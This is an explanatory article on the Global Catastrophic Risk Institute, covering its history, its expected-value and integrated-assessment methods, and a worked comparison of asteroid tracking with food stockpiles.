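# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Small Independent Think Tank

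## What the institute is and the ideas its work relies on

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies events that could wreck human civilization, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid collisions and runaway artificial intelligence. A think tank does research mainly for decision-makers in government or business rather than for other scholars. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011 as an independent nonprofit, and Baum still runs it. Its stated mission is "to develop the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats".

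Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously and lastingly harm human civilization as a whole. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The terms overlap so much that people often use them interchangeably. Baum (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want evidence and arithmetic to guide their charity, that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what some readers there meant by existential risk. The remaining disagreement is about what makes a catastrophe so bad, and Baum and Barrett have a definite view on that.

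### Founders from risk analysis

Baum recalls in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the idea for the institute came from a conversation at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. He had helped organize sessions on global catastrophe there. A few days later he wrote in *Updates*, the log on his website, that he wanted a broad conversation about the subject that included every relevant academic discipline, as well as government agencies, charities and private firms. By December 2011 he was announcing the new organization. Oxford University already had its Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Baum saw a gap in interdisciplinary research, according to Scientific American's *Evaluating the Risk of Events That Could End Civilization*.

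Baum's *Bio* lists degrees in optics and applied mathematics, a master's in electrical engineering with a thesis on computational electromagnetics, and a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on the economics of climate change. He told Scientific American that geography let him "keep one leg in the science and engineering" and put the other in social science, policy and ethics. The dissertation dealt with discounting, the practice of giving a harm less weight because it is far away or far in the future. Barrett came from the risk-management profession. The program of GCRI's *SRA 2011 Annual Meeting* sessions lists him at the firm ABS Consulting. He was GCRI's director of research until late 2024, when he took a post in the US Department of Homeland Security.

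Risk analysts estimate how probable a harmful event is, how bad it would be, and how much a given measure would change either number. The Society for Risk Analysis brings together academics and professionals from government and industry, according to GCRI's *Society for Risk Analysis Meetings*. Risk analysis can justify spending money to guard against very improbable events. Baum (2018), in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, gives the example of the Spaceguard Survey, which Congress and NASA set up in the 1990s to look for large asteroids and comets even though the chance of a collision was around one in 500,000 per year.

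One standard tool is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident into the events and conditions that must combine, by AND and OR, to cause it. For a house fire to go unnoticed until it is too late, a fire must start AND the smoke alarm must fail. The fire can start from bad wiring OR from a pan left on the stove. Suppose the yearly chances are 2% for the wiring and 3% for the pan, and the alarm fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a fire is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), about 4.9%, and multiplying by the alarm's 10% gives roughly 0.5% a year. The tree also helps in deciding where to spend money. Halving the alarm's failure rate halves the risk, while perfect wiring cuts it by only about 40%. But the events may not be independent. Bad wiring can both start the fire and disable the alarm, and then the simple multiplication gives too low an answer.

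Nobody has statistics on global catastrophes like those insurers have on house fires, so analysts estimate the probabilities of many branches through expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists.

Philosophers and computer scientists shaped much of the field, and they work differently from GCRI. In 2015 Baum said that the Future of Humanity Institute develops fundamental theory and GCRI makes it more applied, though he called that a simplification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, was doing technical AI research, which GCRI does not do. Baum had been blunter with the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to its *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), he said that the well-known books by Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and the jurist Richard Posner went through the risks without careful probabilistic analysis. Rees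 had given humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, which Baum thought depended on many poorly understood details.

The risk analysts may not do much better. In the same conversation, Baum conceded that his and his colleagues' estimates of nuclear war between the United States and Russia ranged over several orders of magnitude, which is too imprecise to settle an argument about priorities. John Hallam, an Australian disarmament campaigner, defended the modeling more modestly, and probably correctly, when he told Scientific American that it "enables you to think in a disciplined way" about what one would have to measure, even if unknowable factors decide the outcome.

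### Phases of work, 2010 to 2026

Much of GCRI's output concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more intelligent than humans. Baum's interest in AGI is older than the institute. In 2009 he and two colleagues surveyed experts at an AGI conference on how long human-level AI would take. The rest of the agenda has shifted several times:

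- 2010–2011: Baum and Barrett meet, organize sessions at the Society for Risk Analysis and launch the institute.
- 2012–2014: They try to build a large community around global catastrophic risk, and publish early papers on accidental nuclear war and on how survivors of a catastrophe might recover.
- 2015–2016: Baum (2015), in *February Newsletter*, announces a turn to in-house research and a new flagship, an integrated assessment that puts all the catastrophic risks, and the actions that reduce them, into one framework. A grant pays for work on ASI.
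- 2017–2018: The institute surveys the projects that aim at AGI, models the probability and the impacts of nuclear war, and studies doubt about superintelligence as a political tool.
- 2019–2022: GCRI's *November Newsletter* (2019) reports a year of growth. The team reaches its peak of five, starts a yearly advising program and writes mostly on the governance and ethics of AI.
- 2023–2024: Baum announces a shift to "public scholarship", meaning work for public and policy debates. GCRI surveys 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19 and assesses whether large language models could take over the world.
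- 2025–2026: Baum, now the only core staff member, writes on democracy, world peace and militaries. Baum (2026) lists a symposium on peace in March 2026 and a report on militaries in August.

GCRI turned towards research in 2015 because Baum thought its community building had succeeded but its research had "simply gone farther". Through all the later changes, he has maintained that somebody must consider the risks together. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), he warns that specialists in a single risk can reduce it and increase another without noticing.

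### Expected value and the far future

Judging such a trade requires a common measure. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, so it ranks above a certainty of saving five.

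They also do not discount human welfare, so a unit of it counts the same next week or in a million years, next door or on the other side of the planet. They acknowledge that this position has critics and do not try to refute them. The choice matters a great deal because Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, and without a discount, all of that future counts when anyone evaluates a measure against nuclear war.

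Baum and Barrett note that if there is any nonzero chance of an infinitely valuable future, then reducing the risk of catastrophe has, at least arguably, infinite expected value. Halving the risk and cutting it by a billionth would then both have infinite expected value, so expected value could no longer be used to rank them. Baum and Barrett instead compare how much each dollar reduces the probability of catastrophe, and leave out the size of the catastrophe.

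Some scholars of these risks reject expected value as a starting point. *Democratising Risk* argues that expected-value approaches to decisions under uncertainty are hard to justify and pull the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. This criticism also applies to GCRI, since Baum starts from expected value despite his background in climate research.

### Three futures after a catastrophe, and the reply to Parfit

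Baum and Barrett draw the future as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height is the total welfare of everyone alive at that moment. If nothing much changes, the curve climbs for a while, levels off and continues until the warming Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. It could also shoot upward, if humanity settles space or makes some radical technological breakthrough. They call this "something big". After a global catastrophe the curve can go three ways:

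- Extinction: the curve falls to zero and stays there.
- Survival without recovery: some people live on, fewer and worse off, until Earth gives out. The loss is nearly as large as in extinction.
- Recovery: the survivors rebuild something like present civilization. Billions may have died, yet on a scale of a billion years the loss is small, unless the setback delays "something big".

(Still worse futures are possible, in which total welfare drops below zero. Baum and Barrett leave those aside.)

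The picture matters because it challenges a famous argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, since only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. Many people who put extinction above every other risk rely on some version of this argument. Baum and Barrett reply that it assumes the surviving 1% recover. If they don't, the 99% war puts humanity on the path of survival without recovery, and the loss is comparable to extinction.

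Whether Parfit is right depends on r, the chance that the survivors of a 99% war recover. Let V be the value of the whole future, and suppose recovery regains nearly all of it and failure nearly none. The 99% war then has an expected loss of (1 − r)V, and killing the last 1% loses a further rV. If r is 90%, the second loss is nine times the first, and Parfit is right. At 50% the two losses are equal, and at 20% the first is four times the second. His conclusion therefore requires confidence that the survivors would recover, and he needed to argue for that.

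Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, reviewed earlier work, both the work that puts extinction first and the work concerned with any lasting harm, and found that it generally lacked careful empirical study of the possible long-term paths. Baum therefore says that the assumption that civilization would recover lacks empirical support, which is a weaker claim than saying it is false. If one percent of today's population survived, about 80 million people would remain. The estimates he cites for the smallest isolated human population likely to last for many generations run from 150 to 40,000, so the species would have a good chance of surviving. Whether scattered survivors could rebuild industry, trade and government is a separate question, and the collapses that historians can study, such as those of the Akkadian Empire, the Old Kingdom of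 Egypt and the Maya, were regional.

Baum and Barrett also overstate one part of their case when they describe Parfit as assuming that the survivors recover *quickly*. Speed hardly matters on their time scale, because a recovery that took 10,000 years would use up a thousandth of one percent of the billion years available. A slow recovery is a serious loss only if it delays or shrinks "something big", and nobody knows how to value that. The reply to Parfit is sound, but it establishes that the recovery rate matters enormously, not that the rate is low.

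Baum and Barrett apply the same reasoning to smaller disasters. Bostrom had played down the 1918 influenza and the two world wars because they barely show on a graph of world population. Baum and Barrett reply that the proper comparison is with the world that would have existed without those events, since even a small loss grows very large if it is permanent. This reasoning becomes awkward when the choice is between surely saving one life and a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. They think saving the one life might be better, because one person's survival could also alter the long run. They candidly call the question open, but a method for ranking actions ought to do better on a choice they consider quite plausible.

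### Where an ordinary disaster becomes a global catastrophe

Older definitions of global catastrophe set a minimum level of deaths or damage. One author set the threshold at the death of a quarter of humanity. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put it between ten thousand and ten million deaths, or a billion to a trillion dollars of damage. Baum and Barrett object that such thresholds are arbitrary and not based on any deeper reason for concern.

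They also object to the term "existential". A civilization that survives with reduced prospects still exists, so they see nothing existential about its condition. The usual definition refers to lost potential, but they think what matters is the path humanity actually takes. Some writers solve the language problem by reserving the word for extinction, but this leaves out survival without recovery, the case on which the reply to Parfit depends.

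GCRI prefers an alternative definition from Baum and Handoh (2014), *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*. As Baum quotes it, global catastrophic risk is "the risk of crossing a large and damaging human system threshold". The definition relies on the idea of resilience, a system's capacity to withstand disturbances and remain in the same general state. A global catastrophe exceeds the resilience of the global human system and tips it into a worse state, such as the collapse of civilization. The death toll alone therefore doesn't determine whether an event is a global catastrophe, since the same number of deaths might destroy one society but not another.

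Baum and Barrett concede that the definition does not address long-term effects. They suggest that "permanent catastrophe" would be the most precise term, though they would rather do the analysis than debate terminology. The definition is also open to the complaint in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values, because someone still has to judge which changes of state are "damaging".

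The threshold is also very hard to locate. Global trade lets one region help another after a disaster, but just-in-time supply chains can spread a local failure around the world, and Baum does not claim to know which effect is stronger. No civilization of this scale has ever collapsed, so he has no historical record to use in calculating how severe an event ours could endure.

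## One framework for all the catastrophic risks

Baum and Barrett want to compare the risks despite these gaps. At a colloquium in Los Angeles in March 2017, they presented a plan that starts from four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. An analyst who could answer all four could tell a government or a donor where to begin. Economists already use the term "integrated assessment" for climate models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. GCRI's version would cover every catastrophe in one study.

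### Risk reduction per dollar

The plan's equation for the expected value of an action *a* is:

EV(a) = Σ P(c) ∬ D(c, s, t) U(c, s, t) ds dt

The sum runs over the possible consequences *c* of the action. P(c) is the probability of a consequence, and U is the welfare at place *s* and time *t* if that consequence occurs. The double integral adds up that welfare over all of space and time. D is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Baum and Barrett don't discount welfare, so they set D to 1 everywhere and it drops out. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare a thousand years from now would count for less than a trillionth of welfare today.

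Nobody can work out that integral for a real policy. For their comparison per dollar, Baum and Barrett adapt a formula from a paper of Barrett's:

ECE(a) = (P₀ − Pₐ) × X / Cₐ

An action's cost-effectiveness score is (P₀ − Pₐ)X / Cₐ, where P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, Pₐ is the probability with it, X is the severity of the catastrophe, and Cₐ is the action's cost. Dividing one action's score by another's cancels X, so the two can be compared without estimating how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is 10%. Action A costs $20 million and lowers it to 9.8%, while action B costs $2 million and lowers it to 9.95%. A lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points per million dollars and B by 0.025, so B is two and a half times as cost-effective.

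X cancels only if both actions prevent equally bad catastrophes. If A guards against extinction and B against a disaster one-tenth as bad, A is four times as cost-effective as B. Baum and Barrett acknowledge this limit, but it is more awkward for them than for most people because their reply to Parfit depends on the difference in severity that a single X leaves out.

Cancelling also fails if X is infinite, since infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. One could add a rule that a larger chance of avoiding an infinite loss always beats a smaller one, which sounds sensible but doesn't follow from the formula. Baum and Barrett mention the debate without resolving it.

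### Packing the knapsack

Given a fixed budget, the task becomes what mathematicians call a knapsack problem. A hiker has limited room and must choose the most valuable set of things that fits. Suppose a fund has $10 million and three options, with invented numbers:

- A better early-warning system for missiles costs $6 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 in a million.
- A grain reserve costs $5 million and lowers it by 5 in a million.
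- A method for growing food without sunlight costs $5 million and also lowers it by 5 in a million.

The warning system achieves the most per dollar, but if the fund buys it first, the remaining $4 million can't buy anything else, and the total is 7. The two food projects use the whole budget and achieve 10. The fund therefore has to compare whole sets of actions instead of ranking them by cost-effectiveness and working down the list. Thirty options would give over a billion sets, which a computer can handle, but the hard part is getting the figures for each action's cost and effect.

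Besides equipment, Baum and Barrett's cost term includes the money and staff time needed to persuade a government that is able but reluctant to take an action. They exclude from the problem any action that nobody could or would take.

### Four categories, and how little anyone knows about the best-understood risk

Baum and Barrett sort the risks into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Actions that reduce the risk |
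|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Climate change, biodiversity loss | Clean energy, clean agriculture |
| Technology disasters | Artificial intelligence, biotechnology, geoengineering | Safe designs, governance of technology |
| Large-scale violence | Nuclear war, biological war, bioterrorism | Arms control, better international relations |
| Natural disasters | Pandemics, asteroid collisions, solar storms | Prevention, resilience |

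The categories are useful because one action often helps against several risks in the same category. Cleaner energy and fewer animal products in people's diets would reduce climate change, biodiversity loss and ocean acidification, though not the spread of toxic industrial chemicals, which come mainly from other processes. A single treaty could set laboratory safety rules for several new technologies. The sorting is imperfect, since dangerous germs appear in three of the four categories and an extraterrestrial invasion fits none of them.

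The risks are fairly easy to list but hard to measure, even for asteroids, which are perhaps the best understood. Baum and Barrett point to a 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues that accounted for an asteroid's size, speed, angle and density, and the ground it hits. Earlier work had found that only asteroids at least a kilometer across could cause a "cataclysm", which the 2016 study defined as a release of at least 200 megatons of energy. Reinhardt and colleagues found that 300 meters could be enough, and that most of the risk came from asteroids between those two sizes. Their study covers the physics of an impact, but it doesn't cover how many people would die or whether civilization would recover. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath the largest uncertainty in the whole field.

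### Food reserves and nuclear explosives

Some actions help with several kinds of catastrophe. Nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a large volcanic eruption could put enough material into the sky to block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other catastrophes could cut off food by breaking supply chains. Food reserves and spare capacity in factories and transport would help survivors in all these cases. Baum and Barrett call this a risk-risk synergy. Such resilience is useless only against catastrophes that kill everyone at once, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet or, possibly, a hostile superintelligence.

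Synergies also reduce the need for exact numbers. If a grain reserve protects against both nuclear winter and volcanic winter, a government can favor it without knowing which is more likely. It still needs the numbers to choose between the reserve and other measures.

A risk-risk tradeoff, in which an action lowers one risk and raises another, leaves much less room for error. Baum (2019) analyzed one in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. Engineers might use a nuclear explosive to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth, but a standing program to do this could also affect the risk of nuclear war.

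Baum first considers less controversial ways of deflecting asteroids. If space agencies use those where they can, the nuclear option may matter only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare and very severe. He then considers how the program might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in violence. A government might, for instance, keep warheads it would otherwise have dismantled. Whether that is bad has long been disputed. Nuclear weapons make a major war worse if it happens, but they may also deter states from starting one, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

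The paper reaches no firm conclusion. According to GCRI's summary, Baum judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to raise the total risk. He had been more favorable in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (2015), where he wrote that a dedicated stockpile deserved serious consideration and did not, at first glance, seem to interfere with disarmament.

Rough arithmetic shows why he is so unsure. The Spaceguard Survey was based on a yearly chance of a large collision of one in 500,000. Even if nuclear explosives removed all of that risk, the gain would be two in a million per year. If the yearly chance of an equally severe nuclear war is 1%, raising it by one part in 5,000 would cancel that gain, and lowering it by the same amount would double the benefit. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether the program makes war more or less likely,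 an effect too small to measure, and better data on asteroids would hardly help.

*Global Catastrophes* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) gives the similar example of nuclear power, which can reduce climate change but add to the risks from nuclear weapons. The decision to launch a superintelligence may be the largest such case. A safe superintelligence could help prevent other catastrophes, so the decision depends on both how dangerous it is and how dangerous the world would be without it. By this logic, failing to control the other risks strengthens the argument for launching a superintelligence despite its own risks.

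The simple knapsack also fails when actions have synergies or tradeoffs. In the invented example, the grain reserve and the sunless food project each lowered the chance of catastrophe by 5 in a million, but they might largely save the same people. If the two together achieve only 6, the warning system, at 7, becomes the best choice. An action's value thus depends on which other actions are chosen. Baum and Barrett therefore rewrite their questions to ask about "systems of risk" and "suites of actions" that reduce the total. This correction is right, but it adds a lot of work. If ten actions may all interact, there are 1,023 possible combinations to assess instead of ten separate actions.

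### Where the probabilities would come from

The most thorough test of whether anyone can supply such estimates comes from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They then judged ten methods for producing such numbers by four criteria: rigor, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. The ratings are their informal judgments:

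| Method | Rigor | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical or statistical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
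| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network resembles a fault tree but can handle events that depend on one another, such as a fire and an alarm failure caused by the same bad wiring. Structured elicitation includes the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates.

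No method is best in every respect, and researchers often use even the simple ones badly. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates, both from the same simple model, of the chance that laboratory work on influenza would set off a pandemic. The estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model or data, including every source on artificial intelligence. The review reflects fairly well on GCRI, since it cites Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war as an example of good practice.

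Baum answered in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), which praises the review and builds on it. He splits the probability in two:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. P₂ is the chance that the event, if it happens, causes the collapse of civilization or worse. If P₁ were 1% a year and P₂ were 10%, the chance of collapse or worse from that event would be 0.1% a year. Estimating P₁ requires research on how wars or accidents start, while P₂ requires research on how well survivors cope. Uncertainty about where the threshold of collapse lies affects only P₂.

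Baum also found from the ratings that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. This holds for most of the table, but weighted averages of opinion are both hard to use and not very good. He advised keeping in mind what the number is for. Many decisions don't need a probability at all, and a laborious analysis is wasted on them.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, that there is a trade-off between rigor and accessibility, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. They have a good case. Their original review reports that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and that hardly anyone who publishes estimates of existential risk mentions having had this training. Stating one's reasoning and uncertainty also takes little extra effort.

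Even with such improvements, the integrated assessment would still lack the comparable numbers it needs. The numbers for asteroids come from physics and a geological record, while those for AI come from opinion, so a comparison of the two can be no better than the AI estimate. The better methods in the table were also the hardest for an institute as small as GCRI to afford.

### Hidden values and catastrophes that don't add up

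Even with good probabilities, an expected value depends on what the analyst considers valuable. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn that numbers make these personal moral views look objective, and a policymaker may see only the result. One of their examples is Bostrom's argument that, given a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, even an extremely small cut in existential risk outweighs saving a billion lives today. Someone who sees no loss in people never coming to exist could accept all his probabilities and still reject the conclusion.

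This charge applies less to Baum and Barrett than to most, because they write their ethics as an equation and state the value they chose for D. But their cost-effectiveness score doesn't show that choice. A donor who reads that one project buys 0.025 percentage points per million dollars can't tell that the score counts extinction and a recoverable collapse as equally bad.

Cremer and Kemp also object to models that consider only one hazard at a time. Climate and disaster researchers study the hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and the response, which may itself cause harm. Baum and Barrett's systems of risk would answer much of this objection if somebody carried out the analysis.

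The economists Martin and Pindyck (2014) found a different flaw in valuing catastrophes separately. In *Averting Catastrophes*, they measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption society would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as a permanent tax on consumption. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. They prove that this rule can be wrong when the projects are large or when there are many of them.

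Invented numbers show how this happens in their model. Let there be five equally bad catastrophes. Society would give up 20% of its consumption to eliminate any one of them, and doing so costs only 14%, so all five projects pass the ordinary test. Being willing to live on 0.8 of one's consumption means that eliminating one catastrophe is worth as much as multiplying consumption by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If people's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike gambling with their consumption, is 2, each further elimination adds another 0.25 to the multiplier. But each tax leaves only 0.86 of what was there before. Eliminating *n* catastrophes therefore multiplies consumption, in effect, by (1 + 0.25n) × 0.86ⁿ:

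| Catastrophes eliminated | Effective consumption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.075 |
| 2 | 1.109 |
| 3 | 1.113 |
| 4 | 1.094 |
| 5 | 1.058 |

Society does best by eliminating three of the five catastrophes and living with the other two. The benefits can't simply be added together either. At 20% each, they would total everything society has, but in this model it would give up at most 56% to eliminate all five. Eliminating one catastrophe makes the future richer on average, which lowers the value of eliminating the next.

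The order of priorities can change too. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces three catastrophes, and the first is the best one to avert if it can avert only one. But the best policy overall is to avert only the second and third.

This result supports GCRI's basic complaint about studying risks one by one, and the knapsack compares sets of actions. But it takes the budget as given, and a government planning to spend several percent of national income would also have to work out how large the budget should be. Martin and Pindyck find that ordinary reasoning holds when the projects are small relative to the economy and not too numerous, so it works for a foundation with $10 million to spend.

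### How much of the assessment exists

GCRI never completed its integrated assessment. CSER's talk notice, *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, lists the project's aims as finding the total risk, its most worrying parts and the best ways to reduce it. GCRI has produced the concept, models of some individual risks, a few studies of tradeoffs and one numerical example with asteroids and food stocks. It has not estimated the total risk or ranked actions across all the risks.

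Lack of funding is part of the explanation. In its plans for 2019, GCRI called comparison across risks its "conceptual heart" but said this work had "never received any significant funding". Funders almost always paid for work on a specific risk, and many asked for work on AI. GCRI thought this was a mistake.

But GCRI had its own doubts about risk analysis. The same plans describe it as difficult and expensive, with results that may be inconclusive and that decision-makers may ignore. Interviews with AI experts had taken so long that the institute was asking whether they were worth the time. It concluded that it was often best to work on simpler decisions that didn't require quantifying the risks. That is sensible for a tiny organization, but it doesn't help with nuclear power or asteroid deflection, where the numbers determine whether acting does more good than harm. When Baum (2021) returned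 to asteroids in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, GCRI was still complaining of an "acute shortage of cross-cutting analysis".

Others have since tried to cover many risks at once. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) compares the likelihood of a range of threats, but the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that the comparison is his own assessment. RAND, a much larger American think tank, produced its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) in response to a US law on catastrophic risk. Its researchers took advice from officials at the Department of Homeland Security.

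In December 2025, economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan published *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, which estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural catastrophic risk over the next hundred years. Like Baum and Barrett, they start with a discount rate of zero, though they test others. They find a substantial benefit across a wide range of assumptions about the size of the risk. They also report that most economic models still treat hazards as independent and that most benefit-cost studies cover only one hazard. Their study avoids the second problem by combining the risks, so it can estimate the value of halving the total but can't show which actions would do that or what they would cost.

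## A worked calculation: asteroids, nuclear war and food stockpiles

GCRI's only numerical example is in *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett 2017). The paper compares two ways to protect humanity, tracking asteroids and storing food, and calculates the value of doing research before choosing between them. Barrett means his "very simple, notional" models only to illustrate the method, and they are simple enough to work through by hand.

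### Three risks and two remedies

Barrett treats a global catastrophe as the top of a fault tree in which any one of several events is enough. If the events are independent, the total probability is

p(total) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

As with the two causes of a house fire, the product is the chance that none of the events happens. When the events' probabilities are tiny, adding them gives approximately the chance that at least one happens.

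His three risks are bright asteroids and comets, which telescopes can see long in advance, dark comets called Damocloids, which they may miss until too late, and nuclear war. He gives each a range instead of a single number:

| Risk | Assumption | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bright objects | An impact by an object over 1 km every 300,000 years, with 15% of the objects still undiscovered | 0.58 in a million |
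| Dark comets | Anywhere from zero to four times that impact rate | 7.8 in a million |
| Nuclear war | From zero to 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | 367 in a million |

For nuclear war he uses a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. Its average is the sum of those three values divided by three, which is (0 + 0.0001 + 0.001)/3, or about 0.000367. He also multiplies both impact risks by an uncertainty factor that ranges from 0.5 to 2 and is most likely to be 1, so it averages 1.17. For bright objects, 0.15 × 1/300,000 × 1.17 gives the 0.58 in a million. The three risks total about 375 in a million per year, nearly all from nuclear war.

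The first remedy is to track asteroids and redirect any that threaten Earth. Barrett puts the cost at $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion, and assumes this works only against bright objects. The second is to store a year of food for 7 billion people. At $0.70 per person per day, roughly what the world's poorest people spend on food, that costs about $1,800 billion. Unlike tracking, stored food helps against all three risks. Barrett assumes each remedy removes between 10% and 90% of any risk it works against, with every value in that range equally likely, so the average is 50%.

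The averages then follow quickly:

- Tracking removes half of 0.58 in a million, about 0.29 in a million. Dividing by $7.5 billion gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar.
- Food removes half of 375 in a million, about 188 in a million. Dividing by $1,800 billion gives 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per dollar.
- Without nuclear war, food removes only half of 8.4 in a million, which gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per dollar.

These figures match Barrett's published results. Food is between two and three times as cost-effective as tracking when the analysis includes nuclear war, but tracking is about 17 times as cost-effective as food when it doesn't.

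Barrett also ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new values from the ranges each time. When the model included nuclear war, food stockpiles were the best option with probability 0.8 and tracking with probability 0.2. Without nuclear war, tracking was best with probability 0.999.

The recommendation changes only because the analyst counted one more benefit of the grain. An agency responsible only for asteroids would choose tracking, and it would be right within its remit. The example illustrates GCRI's argument for integrated assessment.

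### What research would be worth

Running both versions also shows how uncertain the choice is, and research could reduce that uncertainty. The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay for research before choosing. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of perfect information in the standard way, as the average result of choosing after learning the truth minus the average result of the best choice made now.

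Suppose one drug is sure to bring a hospital $60,000 of benefit, while another has an equal chance of bringing $100,000 or nothing. Without research, the hospital should pick the first drug. If it could learn beforehand what the second would bring, it would get $100,000 half the time and $60,000 the other half, an average of $80,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $20,000.

That method needs the benefits in money, and published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett therefore works with cost-effectiveness. He reasons that research is worth buying until the cost-effectiveness of the best option after it, with the research bill included, has fallen to that of the best option before it. Let B be the risk reduction from the option chosen before research and C(B) its cost, let A and C(A) be the same for the option chosen afterwards, and let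 w be the price of the research. At the limit,

B / C(B) = A / (C(A) + w)

and therefore

w = C(B) × A/B − C(A)

Suppose a fund plans to buy food, and research then shows that tracking, which costs $7.5 billion, is twice as cost-effective. The fund could spend another $7.5 billion before its results per dollar fell to those of food, so the research was worth up to that much. If the research changes neither the choice nor the estimates, w is zero.

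In Barrett's model, perfect information is worth an average of $2 billion across all runs when nuclear war is included and $400 million when it is not. These are upper limits, since no real study removes all uncertainty. The $400 million figure is also fragile, because it comes entirely from the roughly ten runs out of 10,000 in which food stockpiles beat asteroid tracking.

The derivation in Barrett's appendix also has a weak step. He replaces an average of ratios with a ratio of averages on the grounds that the operations are linear, but division isn't linear. For example, dividing 12 by 2 and by 6 gives 6 and 2, which average 4, while dividing 12 by the average of 2 and 6 gives 3. Using the ratio of averages throughout would put the value of research, with nuclear war included, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, because the fund would save the $1,800 billion food bill in a fifth of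 the cases. The published $2 billion fits applying the formula to each run separately. A break-even price for research is a sound idea, but this number is not a good basis for a research budget.

Barrett suggests starting with rough ranges for every risk and then using such calculations to decide which estimates to refine. Baum is more cautious. He writes in GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction* that analyzing the value of information "adds an extra layer of complexity" and that the choice of what to analyze comes down to judgment.

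### Changing the guess for nuclear war

Barrett calls his nuclear war figure "extremely simple" and bases it only loosely on earlier estimates. Holding everything else at its average and changing that one number gives:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Food, per dollar | Tracking, per dollar | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Tracking |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Tracking |
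| 1.3 in 10,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Nearly equal |
| 3.7 in 10,000 (Barrett's average) | 10 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Food |
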